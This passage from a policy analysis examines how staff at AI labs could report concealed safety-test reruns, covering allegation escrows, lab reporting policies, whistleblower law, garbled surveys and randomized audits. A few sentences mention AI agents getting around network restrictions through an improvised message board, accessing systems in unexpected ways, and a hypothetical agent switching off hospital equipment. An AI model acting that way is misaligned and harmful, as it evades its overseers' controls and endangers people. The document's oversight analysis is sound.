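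Requiring depositors' consent before release prevents some reports from being released. Suppose five people witness a problem, each has a 20% chance of depositing a report, and each depositor has a 70% chance of consenting to its release. At a threshold of two, the chance that a report reaches the recipient falls from 26% to about 15%. To make up for this, the right to refuse would have to raise each witness's chance of depositing from 20% to about 29%. That is plausible, given that Callisto's users disliked having their reports go to a college without warning.

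Asking for consent also rules out the months of delay that would hide a match from a manager probing for one. A depositor who fears such probes more than losing control could therefore choose automatic release when she deposits.

### Whether OpenAI or Anthropic could accept a group report

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), revised in January, covers employees, contractors and anyone else who works for the company. Staff can take a safety concern to the Compliance team or to the Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports and lets Compliance ask the reporter follow-up questions without learning who they are. Compliance can escalate the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

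How a depositor labels her report can affect how it is investigated. OpenAI treats an "AI Safety Concern" as a question about whether the right people are making a decision with enough information, and states that the review is not a formal investigation. An intentional breach of a safety policy counts as "Misconduct", for which an investigator gathers documents and interviews people. The rerun test could fall under either label. Someone is more likely to open the logs if three reports describe it as a possible breach.

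The policy does not rule out a group report, so a lawyer could file all three accounts through the Integrity Line on the same day. This would also help OpenAI, which warns that it may be unable to investigate a report that is too vague, since the three accounts are much less vague together.

The deposits are harder for a lab to accept than the report. The same policy treats unauthorized disclosure to third parties and taking documents out of the company's systems as misconduct, unless the law protects them. OpenAI (2026) separately says that its confidentiality agreements still prohibit revealing trade secrets, subject to the right to make protected disclosures. So the company could welcome the engineer's report in June and discipline her for putting it in escrow in March. To prevent this, a lab would have to state in writing that staff may make deposits with a named escrow agent.

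OpenAI couldn't simply turn its Integrity Line into an escrow. OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports of misconduct within two business days and give an update within 30 days, while an escrow may hold a deposit unread for a year.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive at any frontier lab and finds that it fully or partly addresses 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. But the policy offers no appeal and no separate route for complaints about senior leaders. It also omits some of SB 53's requirements, such as monthly updates to the person who reported. OpenAI may do these things in practice, but employees can't tell from the policy.

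Anthropic's policy, as first published in December 2025, was narrower and covered only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published safety commitments. Anonymous reports went through an outside vendor's software to the Responsible Scaling Officer (Jared Kaplan at the time), or to the company's president if they concerned that officer. The rerun test would have qualified if the limit on test scores was one of the commitments.

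An officer who reads every report has an advantage over an escrow, because the officer can connect the engineer's log entries with the editor's missing number without waiting for a threshold to be met. But each of the three still has to report alone, to an executive. A released group report could go to the same officer. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July also has a section on external review of the company's risk reports. An external reviewer would be better suited to the complaint about the rerun test, which is that a published report left something out.

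### The auditors due by 31 December

In December 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the owner of xAI, agreed to a timetable for carrying out a White House accord. By 31 December each is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Each also aims to have an independent board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

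An auditor already inside the lab could be a very useful recipient. Her requests for logs would look like ordinary work, while a regulator's might make managers wonder who had talked. She would also know enough to tell a software bug from a hidden failure.

Her independence is much less certain, because the company hires her and can presumably replace her. Two people from audit firms have complained that the accord lacks rules for auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a giant loophole, and Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) makes a similar appeal. Both firms could win business from stricter rules, but the complaint is fair, because a cheap auditor who never finds anything would satisfy the accord as announced.

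The auditors' remit may also be too narrow. The companies promised controls to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This wording fits the attack on Hugging Face but is a poor description of the rerun test.

Reporting to the internal teams has a legal advantage over reporting to the auditors. California law protects reports to a colleague who has authority to investigate or correct the problem, which should include members of a safety team with real powers, but it doesn't mention outside auditors. If depositors choose this route, the lawyer should therefore send their accounts to the internal team, which makes the disclosure easier to defend in court, and at the same time to the auditor, which makes it harder for the company to ignore.

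### Which reports the law protects

No single American law covers AI whistleblowers. Protection depends on who reports, what they report and to whom.

| Law | Who it covers | Which concerns qualify | Which recipients count |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | lab employees whose job includes managing the risk of critical safety incidents | a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's transparency rules | the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem |
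| California Labor Code section 1102.5 | employees in California | a violation of any federal, state or local law or regulation | a government agency, a public body holding an inquiry, a superior, or an employee who can investigate or correct the problem |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | current and former workers, contractors, job applicants and others | breaches of many EU laws, including the AI Act | an internal channel or a designated authority; the public only in limited cases |
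| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | AI company employees, and contractors in a 2026 version | a substantial and specific danger, a security vulnerability or lawbreaking | government officials and internal recipients |
| Federal trade secret immunity | any individual | a suspected violation of law | government officials and attorneys, in confidence |

SB 53 sets a high bar for catastrophic risk. Under Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, the risk must threaten more than 50 people with death or serious injury, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of a specified kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who is eligible for protection. SB 53 probably covers the engineer, because she tests models for dangerous abilities. It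 may not cover the operator, who schedules computing jobs, or the editor, who corrects drafts.

Section 1102.5 can fill that gap. SB 53 forbids labs to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a misleading safety report may violate it. Any employee in California who reports a suspected violation of SB 53 to the Attorney General can rely on section 1102.5, whatever her job. The three witnesses should therefore say that the company may have misled the public about a test, rather than argue that the model is dangerous. They have more evidence for the first claim, and it protects all three.

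This doesn't help someone who reports a danger that breaks no law. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* gives the example of a lab that releases a model even though its own tests show it can help make a biological weapon. If the lab is open about the result, it may have done nothing illegal. The engineer could still use SB 53, but the operator would probably have no protection.

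The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would extend protection against retaliation nationwide to people who report dangers that break no law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The Act was still only a proposal in August, when *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) urged Congress to strengthen it. Bullock and Arnold expect it would not protect reports of highly speculative future harms, or disclosures to the media and watchdog groups.

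Article 87 of the EU AI Act applies the Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the act. An EU engineer can report to her company or to a designated authority, and in November 2025 the EU opened an online tool for reports about AI. She can go public only in limited circumstances, such as when she reasonably believes that the public interest is in imminent danger or that reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation.

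Unlike the other protections, the trade secret immunity protects people from liability rather than dismissal. Since 2016 an individual has been able to disclose a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, "either directly or indirectly, or to an attorney", solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity doesn't cover disclosure to a nonprofit with no lawyers or to an EU regulator. It also doesn't cover a depositor at OpenAI who tells a matched depositor at Anthropic how a test works. In an escrow shared between labs, the lawyer should pass on as little technical detail as possible.

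### Whether a deposit counts before release

Suppose the company discovers the engineer's deposit in April, while it is still locked, and dismisses her. SB 53 gives her little help, because its text, reproduced by FindLaw, forbids retaliation for disclosing information to listed recipients, and a private escrow agent is not on the list. On a plain reading, the deposit becomes a protected disclosure only when it is released to a listed recipient.

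Section 1102.5 is more promising. The part quoted in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024) forbids company rules that prevent employees from disclosing violations to an agency. Another part forbids employers from retaliating because they believe that an employee has disclosed such information or *may* disclose it. The engineer could argue that the company dismissed her because her deposit might reach the Attorney General. The company would answer that she had only agreed to a report that might never happen. The text doesn't settle which is right, so a court would have to decide. Her argument is much stronger if her deposit names the Attorney General as the recipient than if it leaves the choice for later.

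The Directive probably doesn't protect a deposit either, because a private escrow is neither the employer's channel nor a public authority. The Directive does protect "facilitators", but defines them as individuals who help with a report in a work-related context, which fits a colleague better than an outside organization. A company may hire a third party to run its internal channel, so a deposit with an escrow that the employer has appointed might count as an internal report as soon as it is made. But the Directive requires an acknowledgment within seven days and feedback within about three months, so the escrow couldn't hold the deposit without responding.

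Trade secret immunity can apply from the first day if the escrow agent is an attorney. It applies less clearly if the agent is a nonprofit that will later forward the deposit to an official. The statute's word "indirectly" might cover that route, but perhaps not if the deposit never reaches an official. A screener who isn't a lawyer raises a similar doubt, which is another reason to put the screener under a lawyer's direction. Even where the immunity applies, it covers only trade secret law, so the company could still try to sue for breach of a nondisclosure agreement.

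For these reasons, a lab escrow should be a law firm, or a nonprofit whose lawyers receive the deposits. That would remove the engineer's most serious legal risk, though it would not make her job safe in April.

### Whether a weak signal is enough

SB 53 and section 1102.5 protect an employee who has "reasonable cause to believe" that her information discloses a violation. She doesn't have to be right, and neither law sets a minimum probability, but she needs more than a hunch. In March the engineer has excellent reason to believe that the test ran five times but very little to believe that anyone hid the result. In the earlier example, one trace raised an outsider's belief to only 14%, which a court could easily find too weak.

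All three traces together raised it to 59%, which looks much more like reasonable cause. But none of the witnesses knew about the others when they deposited. With automatic release, the engineer makes her last decision in March, and the company can argue that a court should judge her belief by what she knew then. With staged release, she decides in June, after the lawyer has summarized the other evidence. This may be the best legal argument for staged release, but it isn't certain to succeed, because the texts don't specify how a court should treat a report written in March and approved in June.

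Other laws use different tests, several of which appear in Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*. Illinois requires a "good faith belief" that an activity poses a substantial and specific danger, which depends more on the employee's honesty than on the strength of her evidence. Federal employees must "reasonably believe" that such a danger exists. The EU Directive gives weak signals more protection because it covers reasonable suspicions about possible breaches.

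The trade secret immunity requires only a *suspected* violation, so the engineer may be free to tell a lawyer about the five runs before she has enough evidence to be protected from dismissal.

Company policies are often the most generous. OpenAI promises not to retaliate against anyone who reasonably believes that misconduct "may have occurred", which the engineer could truthfully say in March. At least four companies said in the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025) survey that they protect good-faith reports without requiring certainty. But AIWI warns that such promises may not be legally enforceable, especially where the employment contract lets the company dismiss people at will.

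Even a clearly protected employee may struggle to prove why she lost her job. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI safety executive whom the company dismissed within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objection, and she disputes the reason it gave. A joint release would help a little because it creates a dated record, and a company that dismissed two of three depositors within a month would find it hard to call that a coincidence.

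### Defamation and old accusations

A depositor who is wrong could be sued for defamation, which in American law usually means a false statement of fact, made to somebody else, that damages a reputation. A deposit that nobody can decrypt shouldn't count as a statement made to somebody else, because nobody has read it. Once the agent opens and forwards it, the recipient has read it, and the agent may also be liable for repeating it.

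The risk is modest for people who are honest and careful. Courts generally give strong protection to reports to government agencies, and some protection to statements made without malice to people who need to know. People who lie get much less protection. Reporting an observation is also safer than making an accusation. "The log shows five runs, and I expected one" is true whatever happened, while "my manager hid a failed test" may be false. The deposit form should therefore have a box for observations first, and a separate box for suspicions. None of the three witnesses knows who ordered the runs, so they don't need to name anyone.

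Delay makes an accusation harder to answer and could leave an innocent manager with no defense. Suppose the engineer deposits a report in March 2026 and the next match comes in 2029. By then the manager may have left, the lab may have deleted the logs, and everyone may have forgotten that a known bug spoiled the first four runs. Asking the lab to keep the logs would reveal the deposit.

An escrow could reduce the unfairness in a few ways:

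- ask each depositor early on for any innocent explanation she can think of;
- let a deposit about a single event expire after two years unless its author renews it;
- give the recipient the date of each deposit along with the date of the event;
- require the recipient to hear the accused before reaching a conclusion.

The accused needs to know the substance of the allegation, such as which test and which published score, but not the depositors' own words, which could identify them. To punish someone, a regulator may eventually need a witness to testify by name. Depositors should know this before they consent.

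An old deposit is still useful if the conduct continues. If staff report reruns on three successive models, the earliest account shows how long the practice has gone on. The recipient can investigate the newest case, whose logs probably still exist, and use the older ones as background.

### When one deposit describes imminent danger

Waiting for a threshold makes no sense if the first deposit reports that an AI agent is inside a hospital's network and switching off equipment. But an escrow agent that has promised to keep deposits locked can't just break that promise, and if the encryption works, the escrow agent can't read the deposit anyway.

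The form should display a lawyer's telephone number and, before encryption starts, ask whether somebody could die or suffer serious injury within the next few days. An employee who answers yes would go straight to the lawyer, who would tell her that one report is enough and offer to make it without naming her.

Some people will answer no and describe an emergency anyway. If a screener notices, the lawyer should call the depositor within hours and urge her to report it. If she refuses, the lawyer may have to stay silent. California's professional rules allow lawyers to reveal a client's confidence to prevent death or serious injury only when the cause would be a criminal act, and a model's malfunction may not qualify. Many other states don't require a criminal act.

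The escrow should therefore get permission in advance. Each depositor could agree that if her account describes an immediate threat to life and the lawyer can't reach her within a few hours, the lawyer may report the danger without naming her. SB 53 gives labs 24 hours to tell an authority about a critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, so the escrow shouldn't take longer than that. It could alert the police, or the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports of such incidents.

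Employees will trust this exception only if it is narrow. Five unexplained runs in a log would not qualify, even on the day before a launch, because they don't show that anybody is in immediate danger. The usual reminder before a launch is enough for the engineer, and she should still be the one who decides whether to report alone.

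## Protecting one reporter without waiting for a second

In the rerun test example, an escrow discloses the engineer's report only if somebody else deposits a matching one. Another approach acts on her report alone, but adds enough random noise to the response that the company can't tell whether anybody reported. This gives her *plausible deniability*, because whatever the company sees could have happened without her report.

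### Why acting on every report can silence people

*Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) models an official who may be corrupt, a witness who sees what he does, and an authority that can investigate him. The official never sees the witness's report, but he sees whether an investigation follows, so he can threaten to punish the witness if one does.

If the authority investigates only after a report, a corrupt official can threaten a witness into silence and never have to carry out the threat. Without a report, the authority doesn't investigate, and it can't tell whether the official is honest or the witness is afraid.

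The remedy is to investigate sometimes without a report. Let σ₁ be the chance of an investigation after a report and σ₀ the chance without one. The ratio λ = σ₁/σ₀ measures how strongly an investigation indicates that the witness reported. When σ₀ is above zero, some investigations happen even though she said nothing, and the official still has to punish her, which harms him too. A lower λ also means he needs a harsher threat to silence her.

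Suppose the engineer is the only person who could have reported, and the lab thinks there is a 10% chance that she did. If σ₀ is zero, an investigation raises that estimate to 100%. With a λ of 10, the estimate rises to 53%, and with a λ of 2, only to 18%.

Investigating after every report isn't ideal either, because a lower σ₁ lets the authority lower σ₀ in proportion and investigate fewer honest people. In Chassang and Padró i Miquel's numerical illustration, the best policy is to investigate after 50% of reports and about 5% of the time when there is no report.

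Their practical advice is to "first get monitors to complain, then scale up enforcement", where the monitors are the witnesses. A regulator could start with a σ₁ of 10% and a σ₀ of 1%, then move to 50% and 5% once reports arrive. The ratio stays at 10, so an investigation reveals no more than before about whether someone reported. If reports then fall, the likely reason is better behavior rather than greater fear of reporting.

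### The experiment in Bangladesh

The best test of this idea took place in a clothing company. For *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023), Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues surveyed 2,245 workers at two Bangladeshi factories by telephone, asking whether a supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year.

They randomly assigned some workers to answer directly and others to *hard garbling*, in which the system recorded every "yes" correctly but also recorded 20% of the "no" answers as "yes". The interviewers explained this beforehand, so a worker whose "yes" leaked could say that the computer had changed it.

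Although nobody can trust a single recorded answer, the overall rate is easy to recover:

estimated share = (recorded share − 0.2) / 0.8

For example, if 26.2% of recorded answers are "yes", about 7.7% of workers actually answered "yes". Only about 29% of the recorded "yes" answers are then genuine, which protects the people who gave them.

| Type of harassment | Direct questions, basic version | Direct questions, all versions | Hard garbling, all versions |
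|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 8.7% | 13.5% |
| Physical | 1.5% | 1.9% | 5.7% |
| Sexual | 1.8% | 2.8% | 7.7% |

The rise in reported sexual harassment from 1.8% to 7.7% slightly overstates the effect of garbling. Some versions of the survey also had interviewers chat with workers to build trust, or left out questions about the worker's team, and the 1.8% comes only from the version without either change. Across all versions, the rise is from 2.8% to 7.7%. After allowing for the other changes, Boudreau and colleagues estimate the effect of garbling at 4.8 percentage points, which is still very large. Neither of the other changes had a clear effect alone.

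The workers had under seven years of schooling on average, so some may have been confused. About 9% got at least one of two comprehension questions wrong. When Boudreau and colleagues counted all these workers as having answered "no", garbling still raised reports of sexual harassment by 3.7 points.

It is harder to rule out that the explanation itself reassured people, since it told them that the system made it "safe to report an issue". But garbling made no difference to how people answered a later sensitive question, which everyone answered directly. A larger trial should help settle the matter. *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale* (Boudreau, 2026) describes a plan to survey 5,377 workers using different rates of garbling. If the effect comes from the reassuring words, the rate shouldn't matter much.

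The machine has to add the noise because respondents may not add it themselves. In an older technique, respondents roll a die in private and must say "yes" on certain numbers, whatever the truth. A frightened worker can ignore the die and say "no", and once everyone does that, a "yes" is incriminating again. *Secure Survey Design in Organizations* (Chassang and Zehnder, 2024) argues that, in theory, this makes the technique no better than asking directly. In the paper's laboratory experiments, hard garbling, in which the machine adds the noise, did work better than direct questions.

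### Whether the victims were alone

Boudreau and colleagues also used the garbled answers to estimate how many of the 112 teams had at least one worker reporting harassment and how many had at least two. These estimates bear on whether a second reporter would ever have come forward.

| Type of harassment | Teams with at least one | Teams with at least two | Chance of a second, given one |
|---|---|---|---|
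| Threats | 72% | 11% | 17% |
| Physical | 25% | 3.5% | 14% |
| Sexual | 40% | 3.3% | 8% |

They conclude that a rule requiring several victims to come forward will miss most cases where victims are isolated, and that escrows are unlikely to help in those cases.

The data don't fully support that. The estimates come from about seven workers per team, but the average team had 53 members. If 7.7% of all members would report sexual harassment, an average team would have about four reporters, and an escrow open to the whole team could well find a match. The margins of error are also wide, and the 8% figure has a standard error of nearly six percentage points. Still, if seven workers each reported independently at the 7.7% rate, teams with at least one reporter would have a second about 22% of the time. The 8% figure is lower than that, which may mean that supervisors tended to pick on one person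 at a time.

Labs also have problems that only one person witnesses, such as when a manager privately presses one evaluator to soften a finding. The rerun test is different because one act left traces with three people, so the factory figures are weak evidence of its chance of a match.

Like the factory workers, lab staff depend on managers who can harm their careers, and they should find the method easier to understand. But garbling removes only some of the danger of answering "yes", and it doesn't reduce the engineer's doubt about what her log entries mean. The survey would have to ask something she can answer, such as whether she has seen anything in the current model's tests that she can't explain.

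It would also need to detect very few genuine "yes" answers among the random ones. Suppose 100 people work on the model and only the three witnesses answer "yes". If the system has a 20% chance of changing each "no" to "yes", the expected number of recorded "yes" answers rises from 20 to 22.4. Random variation alone moves the total by about four in either direction, so nobody would notice the increase.

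The factory survey reduced this problem by fixing the number of changed answers in advance at two in every ten. At the lab, the system could choose exactly 20 people beforehand and record "yes" for them whatever they say. Any total above 20 then proves to the company that somebody really answered "yes". If the total is 23, each of the 23 people could still say that the system had probably chosen them.

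A recipient can take only limited action against anyone on this evidence. VoxDev's *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (2023), a summary by the researchers, says dismissal would require further investigation, but suggests training or a more thorough yearly review for a supervisor. At a lab, the equivalent would be a routine audit of the test records. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2024), in a later presentation of the study, warn that in the long term managers may respond to garbling with harsher retaliation, and workers may learn to make false reports.

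### Hiding a report behind random audits

Garbling protects what an employee says, and Richter and Kusner's partly random audits, described earlier, protect her from what the auditor does next. Richter and Kusner treat AI governance as a central case.

Let *R* be the full list of reports that an auditor receives, and *R*′ the same list with one report added or removed. Let *M*(*R*) be the sequence of audits that results. For every set *A* of possible audit sequences, the guarantee is

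|Pr[*M*(*R*) ∈ *A*] − Pr[*M*(*R*′) ∈ *A*]| ≤ δ

One report changes the chance of the company seeing any given pattern in the audits by at most δ, even if the company knows how the method works and knows about every other report. Suppose the company thinks there is a 20% chance that the engineer reported. Guessing that she didn't would be right 80% of the time. With a δ of 0.1, watching the audits can raise that to at most 82%.

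The protection covers one report at a time. If the engineer files three, δ triples for her. The auditor resets a lab's count to zero after each audit, so if the audit misses her problem, she has to report again and accept a weaker guarantee.

This limit explains why simple randomizing does so badly. With no reports, each of *C* labs has a 1/*C* chance of an audit. Suppose one report arrives about a lab, and the auditor picks the most-reported lab with probability *f* and otherwise picks a lab at random. That lab's chance of an audit rises by *f*(1 − 1/*C*). The guarantee caps the rise at δ, so *f* can be at most δ*C*/(*C* − 1), or about 11% with ten labs and a δ of 0.1. The cap stays the same when fifty people report, because the auditor considers only which lab has the most reports, not the size of its lead.

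If the auditor instead adds noise to each lab's count and visits the lab with the highest total, a large enough number of reports stands out from the noise. The table gives results from Richter and Kusner's formulas for the first of twelve monthly audits, with ten labs, a δ of 0.1, and all the reports about one lab.

| Reports about the lab | Chance of an audit with noisy counts | Chance with simple randomizing |
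|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 13% | at most 20% |
| 3 | 21% | at most 20% |
| 10 | 63% | at most 20% |
| 20 | 97% | at most 20% |

The typical error in each count is about five reports in the first month. It grows slowly with the length of the program, to about seven for a lab that the auditor hasn't visited all year and about 13 by the end of a 1,000-round program if the auditor never visits the lab.

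Richter and Kusner simulated 1,000 audits of 50 organizations, one of which attracted reports five times as fast as each of the others. Using noisy counts to choose which organization to audit worked almost as well as always inspecting the one with the most reports, and much better than simple randomizing. In a separate test of single decisions, the method's errors fell quickly as the top organization's lead grew.

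But the simulated auditor received about eleven reports for every audit, while Psst's Safe received 55 submissions from the whole tech industry in its first year. At that rate, a lab would rarely collect the ten reports needed to steer an audit. Even if all three witnesses to the rerun test reported, they would only double the chance of an audit.

Richter and Kusner had no data from real audits. They also warn that the guarantee doesn't cover leaks from access logs or audits with too narrow a scope.

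### Near-miss reports

Aviation has long had a way to learn from a single report, but it had none in 1974. That year a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. A United crew had narrowly missed the same mountain six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn other airlines. Sharing that one report might have prevented the crash, while a threshold of two reports would not have been met until the crash happened.

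The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) opened a reporting program the following year, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. Reports to its Aviation Safety Reporting System include the reporter's name, so analysts can telephone with questions. They remove the name and other identifying details before adding the report to a public database. The FAA agrees not to use the reports for enforcement, except for accidents and crimes. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty.

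The system has received more than two million reports, far more than any allegation escrow, largely because protection from penalties gives pilots a selfish reason to report. This volume of reports is therefore good evidence that people will admit mistakes to a neutral body, but weaker evidence that they will expose their employer's deliberate misconduct.

Removing names also protects reporters better in aviation, where thousands of pilots fly similar routes. A published account of a lab's agents using an improvised message board could identify the company and perhaps the team. A near-miss system for AI would do better to publish only the general lesson, such as a new way agents get around network restrictions.

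Such a system would still be more useful than an escrow for a technical fault of that kind, because an analyst could act on the first report. It suits the rerun test less well, because someone may have hidden the result on purpose and would be unlikely to report it in exchange for a waived penalty.

### Advice before a report

An employee may need an expert's opinion more than a reporting channel. AIWI's Third Opinion service is for frontier AI staff who are unsure whether what they see is concerning and don't want to disclose confidential information. AIWI also connects people with a vetted network of attorneys.

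The engineer could ask an expert whether it is normal to run a bioweapons test five times before publishing a score. The expert might reply that it is, if the early runs were faulty and the lab keeps a record of them. The engineer could then look for that record. The answer would help her judge what she saw, but she couldn't learn from it about the operator's recurring job unless he had asked the same service for advice.

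AIWI doesn't seem to have published how many people have used Third Opinion. The best evidence of demand comes from Psst, where most people who made contact in the first year wanted to speak to a lawyer right away. Nobody knows how many of the insiders who spoke anonymously to journalists had taken advice first.

### The methods compared

The speeds in this table are rough estimates, since hardly any operator publishes them.

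| Method | Reports needed | Who can learn the reporter's identity | What the result can justify | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escrow with a threshold of two | two that match | the agent, unless encryption prevents it, and later perhaps the recipient | a direct inquiry into a specific problem | weeks, months or never |
| Garbled survey | one can count, but only among many answers | the interviewer, if there is one | training or a routine review | one round of the survey |
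| Audits with noisy counts | about ten to make an audit likely | the auditor | a routine audit | the next audit date |
| Near-miss reporting | one | the analysts, for a short time | a warning or a change of procedure | days or weeks |
| Independent advice | none | the adviser, if she gives her name | her own decision about what to do next | probably days |

The escrow is the only method in the table that lets a recipient present the lab with a specific allegation backed by two people, and the only one that can leave a report unused indefinitely.

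### Combining an escrow with routine audits

A hybrid system could use unmatched deposits. Suppose each of ten labs has a 10% chance of an auditor's visit every month, even if no one has reported a concern. If the escrow holds an unmatched deposit about a lab, that lab's chance rises to 20%. If two deposits match and both depositors consent, the auditor opens a direct inquiry.

The escrow agent would draw the random numbers and tell the auditor only which labs to visit, so no one outside the escrow would see an unmatched deposit. Each routine audit would cover all the lab's recent tests for dangerous abilities. After a visit, the lab's chance of an audit would return to 10% until a new deposit arrived. Depositors would agree to these rules when they joined.

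The table shows the chance that someone checks the lab in the rerun test within three months, assuming that the witnesses who deposit do so at the start and that matched depositors consent.

| Arrangement | If each witness has a 20% chance of depositing | If each has a 3% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Escrow alone, threshold of two | 10% | 0.3% |
| Escrow, plus audits at a fixed 10% a month | 35% | 27% |
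| Hybrid | 43% | 29% |

An audit might miss the reruns, of course, so the true chance of discovering them would be lower.

The hybrid gives a single depositor less protection than the noisy counts do. Over three months, one deposit raises the chance of an audit from 27% to 49%, which corresponds to a δ of about 0.22. By watching for audits, the company could become up to 11 percentage points more accurate at guessing whether a deposit exists. An employee who finds that too risky should be able to keep her deposit out of the draw and wait for a match.

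Dishonest deposits would do little harm. A manager who makes a deposit as a probe makes an audit of his own lab more likely and learns almost nothing from whether the audit happens. Someone with a grudge can at worst cause an extra routine visit, and a hundred junk deposits would raise the odds of an audit no more than one would, as long as none of them match.

Based on Chassang and Padró i Miquel's advice, the auditor could introduce the scheme at rates of 2% and 4% a month, see whether staff make deposits, and then raise the rates to 10% and 20%. An audit would double the odds that somebody had deposited at either pair of rates, so the higher rates wouldn't make any one visit more incriminating.

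Most of the improvement comes from the fixed audits. If witnesses deposit at the 3% rate inferred from Callisto's figures, linking audits to deposits adds only about two percentage points. A regulator that doubts whether staff will use an escrow should therefore pay for routine audits first.
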